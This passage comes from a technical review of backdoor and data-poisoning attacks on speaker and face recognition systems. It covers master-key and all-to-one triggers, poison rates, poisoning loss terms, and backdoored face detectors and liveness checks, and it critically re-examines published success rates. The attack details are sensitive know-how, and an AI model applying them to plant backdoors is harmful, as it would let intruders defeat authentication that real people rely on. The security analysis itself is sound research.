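Another of their experiments gives enough numbers to check this. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on poisoned recordings of 100 to 500 TIMIT speakers, then enrolled all 921 LibriSpeech speakers as unseen users. Every TIMIT speaker's recordings contained the trigger, again at a poison rate of 15%. The last column of the table applies the inequality for averages to the reported mean similarity and is not from the study.

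| Poisoned speakers | Unseen speakers matched | Mean similarity with the trigger | Lowest possible average similarity between two unseen speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 of 921 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 245 of 921 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 862 of 921 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 921 of 921 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 921 of 921 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The jump from 245 to 862 matches is partly an effect of the 0.75 threshold, because the mean similarity moved from just below it to well above it.

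The last two rows raise a larger problem. With 500 poisoned speakers, two different people from LibriSpeech had an average similarity of at least 0.85 with each other, which is above the threshold. No similarity can exceed 1, so if *p* is the share of pairs above 0.75, the more precise average of 0.846 requires:

$$p+0.75\,(1-p)\ge 0.846\;\Rightarrow\;p\ge 0.38$$

At the threshold used to count successes, more than a third of all pairs of strangers would have matched without any trigger, so an operator could not use the system at that setting.

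The further training that poisoned the model seems to have moved the whole population closer together, including people it never used. On a clean model of the same type, outside speakers scored only a little over 0.7 on average even with their closest lookalike, so ordinary pairs must have scored lower. After poisoning, even the average pair scored 0.85 or more. Guo and colleagues explain the effect of dataset size by the better chance of finding a lookalike in a larger collection, but this overall shift seems to be at least part of the cause.

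D-Vector shows signs of the same crowding in the main experiment. At a poison rate of 15%, the trigger's median similarity with enrolled speakers was close to 1. If half the speakers have a similarity of at least 0.98 with the trigger, any two speakers in that half have a similarity of at least 0.92 with each other.

The low equal error rates don't contradict this, because they depend on whether genuine users score higher than strangers, not on how high either group scores. If strangers score 0.85 and genuine users 0.98, a threshold between those scores still separates the groups well. An operator who checked the poisoned model would choose such a threshold, and the trigger would then have to score above it.

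The attack might still succeed in many cases if the operator recalibrates the threshold after training, but the success rate is unknown. In the experiment with 500 poisoned speakers, the median similarity with the trigger was 0.91, so half the speakers would match at a threshold of 0.91. At 0.95 the rate would be lower, perhaps much lower. The reported success rates apply when the operator keeps the threshold at 0.75 after training, which could happen if a company updates its model without recalibrating the threshold.

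### Master-key poisoning of face extractors

Le Roux and colleagues tried to build master keys into five face extractors trained with large-margin losses. They used objects and patterns as triggers instead of a central face. One trigger was a small square of random pixels in the corner of the image, and another was a faint wave pattern across the whole face. They also tested a printed mask pattern on one extractor.

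They poisoned the training data in two ways. In the poison-label version, they added the trigger to 5% of the images and shuffled those images' labels at random. In the clean-label version, they left the labels correct and raised the poison rate to 30%, but added a term to the loss that rewards the network for placing images with the trigger close to ordinary faces:

$$L=L_{\text{face}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\bigl\lVert e_i^{\text{clean}}-e_j^{\text{poison}}\bigr\rVert$$

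Here *n* and *m* are the numbers of clean and poisoned embeddings, and λ is the weight of the new term. Only an attacker who controls training can use this version. An attempt counted as successful if a face with the trigger matched a different person's face without it.

The success rate never exceeded 15.2% across the five extractors, two methods and seven test collections. The table compares the highest success rate for each extractor with that extractor's error rate before poisoning, which is the share of genuine comparisons it rejects when it accepts one impostor in a thousand.

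| Extractor | Training loss | Genuine comparisons rejected, clean model | Highest master-key success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | SphereFace | 16.7% | 15.2% |
| RobFaceNet | ArcFace | 11.7% | 6.3% |
| MobileFaceNet | CosFace | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| ResNet50 | CosFace | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| IRSE50 | ArcFace | 4.7% | 1.5% |

The attack succeeded more often the less accurate the extractor was. This would make sense if weaker extractors place people closer together in the embedding space, but five extractors are a small sample, and their designs differ in other ways.

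Le Roux and colleagues give a related explanation, that the attack worked best on models whose training had converged least, and cite GhostFaceNetV2 as the example. Their detailed results only partly support this. One poisoned GhostFaceNetV2 failed to learn its normal task and rejected 99.1% of genuine comparisons, but the attack's highest success rate on it was 10.6%. The 15.2% success rate came from another poisoned version, which rejected 13.8% of genuine comparisons and was slightly more accurate than the clean one.

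Even the 15.2% success rate probably overstates the effect of the poisoning. It comes from a test that compares frontal with profile views, on which the poisoned model judged 92.6% of ordinary pairs correctly. If half the pairs show the same person and the errors are split evenly between the two kinds of pair, about 7% of pairs of strangers would match without a trigger. With the added loss term, the highest success rate was 9.4%, in a test of different poses. The same estimate gives 14% for ordinary strangers in that test, so the trigger seems to have had no effect there.

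The poison-label results on IRSE50, MobileFaceNet and ResNet50 are more surprising. The success rate was about zero, lower than the match rate one would expect even between ordinary strangers. But when Le Roux and colleagues tested pairs in which both people carried the trigger, the poison-label models matched 95.5% to 100% of them. The networks had learned to place everyone with the trigger in nearly the same spot, far from everyone else.

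Random labels could explain this. An image with the trigger may be labelled as any of tens of thousands of people, so training doesn't favour placing it nearer to one than to another, and the natural solution is a point equally far from everyone. In a crowded space, that point is the centre and is close to most people, whereas in a well-spread space it is close to nobody. The same kind of poisoning could then produce a master key in one model and an all-to-one backdoor in another. This is an interpretation of the results, and confirming it would require measuring where the triggered images lie relative to the centre.

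### Why voices and faces gave such different results

Because of the geometry of the embedding space, a single voice or face can match everyone only if the extractor places people close together. The geometry doesn't explain why an extractor would do so. The voice and face experiments differ in several respects, and no study has varied these one at a time.

The difference may come from the number of people in the training data. Guo and colleagues trained on hundreds of speakers, while the face training set contained about 85,000 people. Keeping so many people apart may leave the network less able to move them all towards a trigger. The loss function may also matter, since a large-margin loss directly penalises placing different people close together. Voices may also be more alike than faces, or speaker models may be less mature. Finally, the face attack used arbitrary patterns, whereas MASTERKEY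 started with a voice already at the centre of the embedding space. Le Roux and colleagues did not try to find the best settings for each attack, so a central face might work better than their patterns.

Control over the loss function is a less likely explanation. Zhao and colleagues brought one recording close to most new speakers by adding a similar term to a speaker model's loss. The corresponding term failed on faces, though its weight may have been too low.

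ECAPA doesn't fit well with the idea that large margins prevent crowding. Developers commonly train it with the ArcFace loss, yet MASTERKEY's trigger matched 64.1% of speakers on the clean version. One possible reason is that the recordings differed from those the model was trained on. In *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (2025), a public ECAPA model trained on VoxCeleb with the ArcFace loss had an equal error rate of 0.90% on a standard VoxCeleb test. *OpenSVBench* (2026) tested 18 public speaker models on 26 sets of comparisons from different settings. In those tests, what appears to be the same ECAPA model had an average equal error rate of 13.55%, compared with 11.23% for a ResNet model near the top of the ranking.

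Current speaker models can lose much of their accuracy outside the conditions they were trained for. This makes it easier to build one voice that matches many people if strangers' embeddings move closer together, but not if the errors come only from recordings of the same person moving further apart. Both changes raise the equal error rate, so that figure alone can't show whether a model has become more vulnerable to such a voice.

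The newest backdoor research on voices has not directly tested whether one voice can act as a master key. *GDBack* (2026) uses a trigger that delays some frequencies slightly more than others. It succeeded in 97% of cases on average, but the task was speaker identification, where the system picks a speaker from the training data. *STEP* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, includes open-set verification, but uses Zhai and colleagues' older cluster attack on a d-vector model trained on TIMIT. The clicks in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* worked on enrolled speakers only through similar training speakers, so they don't test this either.

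A backdoor's high success rate may not carry over to new people. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes a backdoor that uses converted voices as triggers and succeeded in 99.94% of cases with 1% of the data poisoned. Its success rate dropped sharply when the test voices did not match those in the training data.

A convincing test of MASTERKEY on a current speaker model would need a matching clean model, separate thresholds, and thousands of training speakers. The researchers would also have to report how similar unseen speakers are to one another before and after poisoning, to show whether the attack had moved the trigger or the whole population.

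## Triggers that make any two carriers match

In an all-to-one backdoor, the trigger moves the embedding of everyone who carries it, including the insider at enrolment, to one spot, which may be far from every ordinary user's embedding. The backdoor therefore doesn't depend on users' embeddings lying close together.

### One spot for every carrier

In the poison-label version, the attacker adds the trigger to images of many people and labels them all as the target, one person in the training data. The network learns to place these images near the target's vector. As with the master key for Siamese networks, the label stays the same while the faces change, so the network learns to ignore the carrier's face, and the trigger should also work on new people.

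Suppose that, with the trigger, the insider's embedding lies 15 degrees from the spot and an attacker's lies 20 degrees from it. The two embeddings are then at most 35 degrees apart, so their similarity is at least 0.82, which passes a threshold of 0.7. By the product rule for unrelated deviations, the similarity is usually closer to cos 15° × cos 20° = 0.91. By the same rule of thumb, two carriers match at threshold δ if each has a similarity of about √δ with the spot, or 0.84 for a threshold of 0.7.

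This condition applies only to the carriers, whereas a master key works only if ordinary users are crowded together. Large-margin training hinders a master key but helps an all-to-one trigger, because the loss treats the carriers as images of one person and so packs them closely together and leaves a gap around them.

The disadvantage for the attacker is that the trigger doesn't unlock accounts enrolled without it. The target's account may be an exception, because the target's genuine photographs have the same label as the poisoned ones. If the target or a close lookalike enrols without the trigger, carriers may match them too. Le Roux and colleagues tested their all-to-one models only on pairs in which both people carried the trigger, so their results don't show how large this risk is.

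The insider also takes a risk. The stored embedding no longer resembles the insider's bare face, so they have to bring the trigger on every visit, and the system records every intruder under the insider's name.

Success rates for random pairs may understate what a careful attacker can achieve. If a trigger works perfectly on 70% of people and not at all on the rest, it works on both members of a random pair only 49% of the time. An attacker who tries several insiders and keeps one on whom the trigger works raises the success rate to 70%.

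### Closed-set attacks in open-set systems

In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoors designed for classifiers also work in open-set recognition. They used FaceNet, ArcFace and two newer models, MagFace and QMagFace. The triggers included a mask, a hat, a red square, and both digital and physical sunglasses.

The researchers trained the models to distinguish 5 to 100 people, then tested them on two collections of face photographs, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and WebFace. They measured how often each model failed to match two photographs of the same person without the trigger, and how often it failed to link the trigger to the target. The table shows the results for ArcFace with the hat on LFW, at a threshold that accepts one stranger in a thousand. The last column gives the attack's success rate, calculated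 from its failure rate.

| People in training | Genuine comparisons rejected, no trigger | Trigger linked to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.9% | 27.2% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 66.7% | 89.8% |
| 50 | 44.5% | 82.6% |
| 75 | 39.6% | 85.8% |
| 100 | 41.0% | 73.6% |

The hat often worked, but the model turned away four genuine users in ten, which made it nearly useless for recognising faces. Across the hat, the square and both kinds of sunglasses, the models rejected between 34.9% and 99.5% of genuine comparisons at this threshold.

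The trigger was also less reliable on the other models. With 100 people in the training data, the hat succeeded in 28.4% of cases on FaceNet, 13.7% on MagFace and 39.3% on QMagFace. The red square barely worked on MagFace, whose scores separated true from false matches about as well as chance.

Physical sunglasses sometimes worked better than digital ones. On ArcFace, the best result on LFW was 98.4% for the physical pair and 78.1% for the digital pair, while on WebFace it was 59.3% for the physical pair and 83.1% for the digital pair. The model that reached 98.4% rejected 58% of genuine comparisons.

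A backdoor can work in a classifier but fail in verification because a classifier only picks the nearest label. Suppose one carrier's embedding lies 40 degrees to the left of the target's vector and another's lies 40 degrees to the right, and everyone else's vector is further away. The classifier labels both carriers as the target. But the two embeddings are 80 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.17, so a verification system does not match the carriers with each other.

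The damage to ordinary recognition probably has a related cause. A network that only has to distinguish five people can succeed with a few features and lose the rest, including many it would need to recognize strangers. This fits the table, where the share of rejected genuine comparisons falls from 97.9% to about 40% as the number of people rises.

Voth and colleagues proposed a new training loss, the Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, to make backdoors work in open-set systems. Dane (2023), a co-author, had described the method in a bachelor's thesis. The first part of the loss preserves normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, which addresses the main weakness of the conventional attacks, their damage to ordinary recognition. The second part produces the malicious behaviour when the trigger is present. Dane calls the resulting attack highly effective, but only an attacker who controls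 training can add such a loss.

### Poisoned data without a special loss

Le Roux and colleagues found that an attacker can plant an all-to-one backdoor with poisoned data alone. They trained five face extractors on MS1MV2, a dataset of about 5.8 million images of 85,000 people that Deng and colleagues released. They trained each extractor on clean images for 120 epochs, or passes through the data, then on poisoned data for 70 more, using ordinary large-margin losses throughout.

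In the poison-label attack, 5% of the images carried the trigger and the target's label. The trigger was either a small square of random pixels or a wave pattern across the face. With each one, all five extractors matched 100% of pairs of different people who both carried the trigger, in all seven test collections. A printed mask pattern also reached 100%, but the researchers tried it only on MobileFaceNet.

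Some of the people in these tests may have appeared in the training data, because collections of celebrity photographs overlap and the study describes no step to remove duplicates. This probably matters little, since the trigger appeared on so many different faces during training that the network could hardly have learned the response separately for each person.

Poisoning barely reduced accuracy in normal recognition. At one false acceptance in a thousand, the poison-label models rejected between 4.5% and 14.5% of genuine comparisons, compared with 4.7% to 16.7% for the clean models. The clearest exception was MobileFaceNet with the square, whose rejection rate at one false acceptance in ten thousand rose from 15.3% to 20.1%. The clean models did not get the extra 70 epochs of training, which might have improved them, so the true loss of accuracy may be slightly larger.

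The clean-label attack's results varied much more. With the square, the success rate was between 0.1% and 7.3% on four extractors, no more than expected for pairs of strangers. The fifth, IRSE50, failed to learn its normal task properly. With the wave, the success rate ranged from 6.0% on ResNet50 to 83.8% on RobFaceNet, and also depended on the test collection. The mask on MobileFaceNet again reached 100%.

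The clean-label square may have failed because too few images were poisoned. If the 30% poison rate is a share of the target's images, and the target has about 68 images, which is the average, the attacker alters only about 20 of the 5.8 million images, compared with 290,000 in the poison-label attack.

### Triggers that also work on clean extractors

Some of the clean-label successes may have little to do with poisoning. Le Roux and colleagues also tested complete face recognition systems, and in some tests the backdoor was only in the liveness check, which is meant to reject printed or replayed faces. Those tests show how often a clean extractor matches two different people who both carry the trigger. The table compares these rates with those of poisoned extractors in the same kind of system, counting only the extractor's decisions.

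| Extractor | Square, clean | Square, clean-label | Square, poison-label | Wave, clean | Wave, clean-label | Wave, poison-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 4.6% | 7.1% | 97.5% | 66.6% | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| IRSE50 | 0.5% | 41.7% | 95.6% | 21.0% | 39.5% | 48.0% |
| MobileFaceNet | 2.9% | 4.1% | 97.8% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| ResNet50 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 97.2% | 64.7% | 74.2% | 95.6% |
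| RobFaceNet | 11.5% | 15.2% | 97.9% | 95.5% | 93.8% | 95.7% |

With the square, poison-label training accounts for nearly all of the success. But a clean RobFaceNet already matched 95.5% of pairs with the wave, and clean-label poisoning did not raise that rate. On the other four extractors, clean-label poisoning raised the match rate by 2.6 to 18.5 percentage points. The wave covers the whole face, so it probably hides features the extractor needs to tell people apart.

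The comparison is approximate because the figures for clean extractors come from printed or replayed faces, while the others come from live ones, and the square was somewhat smaller in the tests of the liveness check. The wave may also have less effect on a clean extractor outside a complete system. When Le Roux and colleagues tested ResNet50 separately, the clean-label wave made at most 22.8% of pairs match, compared with 74.2% in the table.

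The mask's 100% success rate after clean-label poisoning is even weaker evidence of a backdoor, because the mask's pattern comes from FIBA, the attack by Chen, Shen and colleagues that needs no poisoned training data. In the complete systems, a FIBA pattern made between 90.2% and 97.1% of pairs match on clean extractors.

If an attacker can already use a FIBA mask, the main benefit of poisoning is a less conspicuous trigger, because the square covers less than 2% of the face image.

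### Why the two studies disagree

Voth and colleagues found that conventional poisoning worked poorly in open-set systems, but Le Roux and colleagues reached 100% success with poisoned labels and no special loss. The most likely reason for the difference is the number of people in the training data. Voth and colleagues trained on at most 100 people, too few to keep the extractor useful for people it had not seen. Le Roux and colleagues continued training good extractors on about 85,000 people, so most of the training still taught the network to distinguish faces.

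With so many people, the network also can't spread the carriers' embeddings as far apart. Each one has to be closer to the target's vector than to any of 85,000 others, by a set margin, so any two carriers are likely to match each other.

The tests also measured different things. Voth and colleagues checked whether a face with the trigger matched the target identity, whereas Le Roux and colleagues checked whether two carriers matched each other. Two carriers can pass the second test anywhere in the embedding space, as long as their embeddings are close together.

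The two studies are therefore compatible, although neither tested this explanation directly. A direct test would repeat the attack with hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of people while keeping the model, loss and trigger the same. If the explanation is right, a special loss is mainly useful to an attacker who controls training but has photographs of only a few people.

### How few poisoned images are enough

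Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poison rate step by step for the poison-label square on MobileFaceNet. They trained in batches of 1,024 images. The middle three columns of the table are calculations based on 5.8 million images and random batches.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images in total | Average per batch | Batches with at least one | Success in seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 290,000 | 51 | 100% | 100% |
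| 0.01 | 58,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 29,000 | 5.1 | 99% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 5,800 | 1.0 | 64% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 2,900 | 0.5 | 40% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 580 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4–4.2% |

The attack still worked almost perfectly with one poisoned image in 2,000, but failed with one in 10,000. It succeeded slightly less often with one in 1,000 than with one in 2,000, which suggests some random variation between training runs. The exact point of failure could therefore shift if someone repeated the experiment.

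Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the network forgets the trigger when too many batches pass without a poisoned image. This is plausible, but occasional gaps alone can't prevent learning, because the attack still succeeds at a poisoning rate of 0.0005, where about 60% of batches contain no poisoned image. For the explanation to hold, the network would have to retain the trigger over a typical gap of two batches but lose it over a gap of ten.

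The total number of poisoned images fell at the same time, from 2,900 to 580, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Repeating the 0.0001 test with batches of 5,120 would help, because each batch would then contain half a poisoned image on average, as in the successful test, while the total would remain 580.

For smaller datasets, it matters whether the attack depends on the rate or the total number of poisoned images. In a set of 500,000 images, a rate of 0.05% means only 250 poisoned images, but if the attack depends on the total number, an attacker might still need 2,900, or almost 0.6% of the set.

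Some backdoors work at a poisoning rate of about 0.0001. Chen, Liu and colleagues' 2017 glasses attack worked with 57 poisoned images among about 600,000. Their network only had to label faces with glasses as the target, while an all-to-one backdoor has to bring the carriers' embeddings close to one another.

Even 2,900 images under one name would be conspicuous, since that is about 43 times the dataset's average per person. Limiting the number of images per person could therefore stop this version of the attack.

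### Master-key poisoning that works for an insider

Le Roux and colleagues tried to build master keys with random labels, but mostly produced all-to-one backdoors instead. This happened on all five extractors, excluding GhostFaceNetV2 with the square trigger, which failed to learn its normal task.

Random labels may have this effect because a face is useless for predicting them. Suppose the training data contain κ people, and let *p*<sub>j</sub> be the probability that the network assigns to person *j* for an image with the trigger. If every label is equally likely, the average loss, leaving out the margins, is:

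$$\bar\ell=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{j=1}^{\kappa}\log p_j\;\ge\;\log\kappa$$

The loss is lowest when the network gives everyone the same probability. With three people, that minimum is log 3, or 1.10. If the network still recognises the face and assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the average loss is 1.61. Training therefore pushes the network to ignore the face when the trigger is present, as it does when all the poisoned examples are labelled as one target.

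A model could ignore the face and still put carriers in different places. But with 85,000 people and only 512 dimensions, few directions are about equally far from everyone, so the carriers probably gather in one of them.

The clean-label master-key models were trained on correct labels, so the face remained useful for prediction. They matched between 0.5% and 46.0% of carrier pairs, except for RobFaceNet with the wave trigger, which matched 84.8%. The added loss term should also pull carriers towards a common centre, but it was apparently too weak to outweigh the labels.

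Random labels could make the poisoning harder to notice. At a poison rate of 5%, each person in the training data would have about three altered images on average, instead of one person having all 290,000. A limit on images per person would not detect this.

However, the random-label square did not work in complete systems. On the four extractors that had learned their normal task, it matched only 0.6% to 12.3% of carriers, about the same as on clean extractors. The square with a single target still matched more than 95% under the same conditions. Le Roux and colleagues describe reused master-key models as comparable to dedicated all-to-one backdoors. This is not true of the square, but it is more accurate for the wave, which often works on clean extractors anyway.

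### Make-up and voices

*FIDA* (2026) uses slight changes in make-up or eyebrow shape as triggers for self-supervised face encoders, networks that learn from images without identity labels. The paper argues that people will mistake these changes for ordinary variation, and that the changes will survive compression and blur better than fine pixel patterns. A trigger of this kind that made two carriers match would be far less conspicuous than a printed square.

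A natural-looking trigger has a disadvantage for an all-to-one attack, because innocent users may carry it too. If the trigger is an eyebrow shape that 5% of users have, both members of a random pair will have it in 0.05², or 0.25%, of cases. These matches would raise a normal false acceptance rate of 0.1% to about 0.35%, which a careful operator might notice.

Recent voice research also uses "all-to-one", but with the older meaning. In *GDBack*, the attacker alters recordings from many speakers and labels them all as one target. No insider enrols with the trigger.

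An insider attacking a voice recognition system may not need a backdoor. The insider can enrol with a recording and give copies to other people. Even a clean model should accept the copies, because the same recording produces the same embedding. A backdoor would be useful mainly when the system asks callers to speak a new phrase and the trigger has to override their own voices.

This might work, because a single click made Fortier and colleagues' identification model give many different speakers the same label. But a shared label does not guarantee that the embeddings match. A direct test would be to enrol a new speaker with the click, then have other new speakers claim that identity while speaking different sentences with the same click.

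## How far the results carry over to physical triggers, complete systems and other biometrics

Most of the success rates so far come from tests in which researchers altered image or sound files and passed them straight to the model. At a real door with face recognition, the attacker has to show the trigger to a camera, and other software processes the picture before the extractor receives it. Capture and processing may damage or remove a trigger that makes every pair of carriers match when the extractor is tested alone.

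### Between the camera and the extractor

A face recognition system starts with a detector, a network that finds the face in the picture and marks a few landmarks on it, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. The system then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping the picture so that the eyes always land in the same places. The face must then pass the liveness check, usually another network, before it reaches the extractor.

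Face detection, alignment and liveness checks can each stop a trigger from working. If a pattern covers too much of the face, the detector may miss the face. Alignment can cut off a trigger near the edge of the face, and it can blur a fine trigger because scaling recalculates every pixel. The liveness check looks for signs of printing or replay, and it may reject an image if the trigger resembles those signs.

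Le Roux and colleagues saw signs of all three effects. Their wave pattern across the whole face lowered the detection score from 99.2% to 94.2%. They also trained a liveness model to accept fake faces that carried a small computed pattern. The model accepted all of these faces on its own but only 7% in a complete system, probably because alignment damaged the pattern. A clean liveness model passed only 20.5% of live faces that carried a small square of random pixels.

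Adding the square appears to have lowered the pass rate from 96% to about 20%. The published results label the 96% a false rejection rate, but it is probably the share of live faces that the model accepts without the square. A 96% false rejection rate would mean that the clean system turned away nearly every genuine user, which is hard to believe because the same liveness model had an equal error rate of 2.8% on its own.

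### Multiplying the stages

Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness models and five extractors into 20 complete systems and tested 15 attack scenarios, with a backdoor in at most one model at a time. They used pictures of 256 people and inserted the triggers digitally before detection. Their survival rate estimates how often an attack gets through the whole system:

$$S=D\times L\times M$$

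*D* is the detection score for faces with the trigger, and *L* is the share of detected faces that the liveness check accepts. *M* is the share of pairs of different people that the extractor matches when both carry the trigger and have passed the earlier stages.

One of the systems uses MobileNetV1 as the detector, AENet as the liveness check and MobileFaceNet as the extractor. If only the extractor has a backdoor, planted with poisoned labels, the results for the wave and the square are:

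$$\begin{aligned}
\text{wave:}\quad & 0.942\times0.794\times0.953=0.713\\
\text{square:}\quad & 0.990\times0.205\times0.978=0.198
\end{aligned}$$

The extractor matches faces with the square trigger slightly more often than faces with the wave. The square still does much worse overall, because four out of five faces with it fail the liveness check.

The formula uses average precision for *D*, which only approximates the share of faces that the detector finds because it also penalises false detections. More importantly, the formula includes detection and liveness only once, although an all-to-one attack involves two pictures, the insider's at enrolment and the attacker's later. It therefore describes the attacker's chances after the insider has enrolled.

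In the threat model that Le Roux and colleagues describe, the insider's picture goes through the same detector and liveness check. If the insider has only one attempt, and the two people's failures are independent, both factors count twice:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{wave:}\quad & 0.942^2\times0.794^2\times0.953\approx0.53\\
\text{square:}\quad & 0.990^2\times0.205^2\times0.978\approx0.04
\end{aligned}$$

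The wave trigger loses a quarter of its success rate, and the square trigger loses four fifths. An insider who can keep trying until the system accepts a picture brings the rates back to 71.3% for the wave and 19.8% for the square. Three independent attempts by the attacker would raise the square's rate from 19.8% to 48%, though attempts with one fixed trigger are rarely independent.

The match threshold in these systems also seems lenient. The results column labelled as the extractor's false rejection rate more likely shows how often ordinary strangers match. It is 99.6% for an extractor that had broken down and matched everybody, and such an extractor would reject hardly any genuine users. For the clean extractors, the rate ranges from 0.7% to 14.4%. An operator who wanted to keep strangers out would choose a stricter threshold, which would probably lower the survival rates, especially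 for triggers such as the wave that already work on clean extractors.

### A backdoor in the detector or the liveness check

An attacker can also poison one of the models that run before the extractor and leave the extractor itself clean. Le Roux and colleagues tested two backdoors in detectors. One, a false-face backdoor, makes the detector report a pattern as a face. The insider enrols with this pattern and the attacker later presents it again, so the extractor receives two nearly identical pictures and matches them.

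A landmark backdoor leaves the real face in place but marks the eyes and mouth where they would be if the head were tilted by 30 degrees. Alignment then corrects this nonexistent tilt and sends a crooked face to the extractor. Because the extractor learned from upright faces, it can fail to tell people apart when their faces are crooked. IRSE50, one of the five extractors, matched 97.1% of pairs of crooked faces carrying the wave. In a separate test with upright fake faces, it matched 21.0% of pairs with the wave, so most of the matches in the first test seem to result from the crookedness.

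In the system with MobileFaceNet, the landmark backdoor with the wave had a survival rate of 93.4%, higher than any backdoor in the extractor itself.

A backdoored liveness check accepts a printed or replayed face if it carries the trigger. With the wave as the trigger, this attack had a survival rate of 82.5% in the same system. The liveness backdoor only gets the faces to the extractor. They match there because even a clean MobileFaceNet extracts similar features from different people's faces when they carry the wave. The wave has a much weaker effect on IRSE50, and the survival rate with that extractor drops to 19.3%.

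The table shows how much the results depend on the other models. Each range covers ten systems, one for each pairing of two detectors with five extractors. All the extractor backdoors in the table come from poisoned labels with a single target.

| Backdoored model | Trigger | Survival with AENet liveness check | Survival with MobileNetV2 liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Square | 17.7–19.9% | 19.8–20.8% |
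| Extractor | Wave | 35.9–78.3% | 34.8–68.6% |
| Liveness check | Wave | 19.3–91.5% | 18.5–84.9% |
| Detector, false face | Opaque square | 31.8–43.1% | 1.9–4.4% |
| Detector, false face | Wave | 68.3–72.3% | 72.9–84.1% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Wave | 81.7–93.9% | 0.7–1.6% |
| None | FIBA mask | 21.9–23.8% | 24.3–26.3% |

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoor is enough to hijack a face recognition system. The table supports this for only some combinations of models. The most successful attack works when the liveness check is AENet, which accepts nearly all of the crooked faces, but almost always fails when it is MobileNetV2, which rejects around 98% of them. An attacker who supplies only the detector may not know which liveness check the customer will add.

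The FIBA mask in the last row needs no poisoning, yet it survives slightly more often than the square does on a poisoned extractor. In a complete system, too, the square's only advantage is being less conspicuous.

Both liveness models are simple networks that classify single images as live or fake. Le Roux and colleagues call this one of the main limitations of their study, because companies keep the best methods and data private. A commercial check that also measures depth or infrared light might stop more of these attacks or let through a trigger that AENet rejects.

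In a further experiment, Le Roux and colleagues added a network that rejects poor-quality pictures before the liveness check. With a backdoored MobileFaceNet, the square's survival rate was 51.3%, compared with 19.8% in the main test. A filter should not help the attacker that much. This one let through 90.3% of the faces, so even if it removed only faces that would have failed the liveness check, the pass rate at that check could rise from 20.5% to no more than 22.7%, but the reported rate is 59.4%. Something else must have differed between the two tests, so the result is weak evidence of how well a quality filter protects a system.

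### Using a photograph of the victim

The survival rate covers only pairs of people who both carry the trigger. A backdoored liveness check also allows a simpler attack, in which the attacker shows a photograph of the victim with the trigger added. The extractor should then match the photograph to the victim's enrolled image, since both show the same person. The victim may have enrolled normally, long after training, and the attacker needs no insider.

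Le Roux and colleagues note that a printed photograph with the trigger could get past the liveness check, but they did not measure how often it would match the victim's normal record. Their figures allow a partial estimate for the square trigger, which covers little of the face. In the system with MobileFaceNet, about 43% of fake faces with the square reach the extractor if the backdoor is in AENet, and 73% if it is in MobileNetV2. Without the square, the same backdoored models let through about 19% and 15% of fake faces, respectively.

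These figures are upper limits on the attack's success, because the extractor still has to match the photograph. It probably would in most cases, since the square barely affects how a clean extractor compares different people. Glasses might work less well as a trigger because they hide the area around the eyes.

A liveness backdoor could therefore be more dangerous than a backdoor in the extractor for customers who enrol normally. The attacker doesn't have to find one embedding close to everybody's, which is the main difficulty in making a master key. The attacker does need a photograph of each victim, but for many people one is easy to find.

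### Objects in front of a real camera

Researchers have tested physical triggers on faces since 2017, when Chen, Liu and colleagues put sunglasses on their friends. Wenger and colleagues studied backdoors in the physical world in 2020 and 2021. *MakeupAttack*, by Sun, Jing and colleagues, lists their work among the attacks that use facial accessories. Le Roux and colleagues group the work with studies that assume a closed set or test a single component, so its results are not evidence about people who enrol after training.

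Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note as their physical trigger. They took 20 photographs of a hand holding the note at different angles, cut out the note and added it to training images for MobileFaceNet. The varied photographs prepare the network for changes in the note's angle and appearance. In digital tests, the trained extractor matched 100% of pairs of people with the note, and it was about as accurate as the other models on ordinary faces.

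The researchers then connected the extractor to a real camera, with MobileNetV1 as the detector and AENet as the liveness check. Ten people held the note up to the camera in nine sessions over two days. About 70% of pairs of pictures taken on the same day got through the whole system, compared with about 20% of pairs taken on different days. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

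The 20% figure is more relevant to an all-to-one attack, because the insider enrols first and the other attackers usually come later. An insider might improve the odds by enrolling under lighting typical for that camera, or by enrolling several times if the system allows it.

Both figures are rough. Each day produced a little over 50 pairs, so if the pairs were independent, the margin of error around 70% would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because the same ten people appear in many pairs. Le Roux and colleagues also do not report a match rate for a clean extractor with the same note, so the test does not show how much of the success comes from the poisoning.

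How people handled the note also mattered. The trigger failed when a hand covered two or more sides, when someone crossed the note out or drew a large circle on it, and when squeezing the note made its lighting uneven. The network had apparently learned to detect clean edges around a large beige area. An attacker can hold the note carefully but has less control over the light in a building's entrance.

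Printed triggers for backdoored detectors gave mixed results. When the insider and the attacker used the same false-face pattern, Le Roux and colleagues measured a survival rate above 95%, compared with at most 84.1% in their digital tests of false faces, but they do not report the number of trials. The landmark backdoor had the highest digital survival rate but was unreliable when printed. The detector kept switching between the true and the shifted landmarks, and the researchers could not calculate a survival rate.

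Make-up could be a less conspicuous physical trigger, but *MakeupAttack* tests it only digitally, using a network to add make-up to existing photographs. The target models only choose among the 62 or 270 people in their training data. Average success was 96.0% on the smaller dataset and 99.8% on the larger one. It is not yet known whether real make-up, applied by hand to a new person, would work as well.

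### A synthetic voice through loudspeakers and telephones

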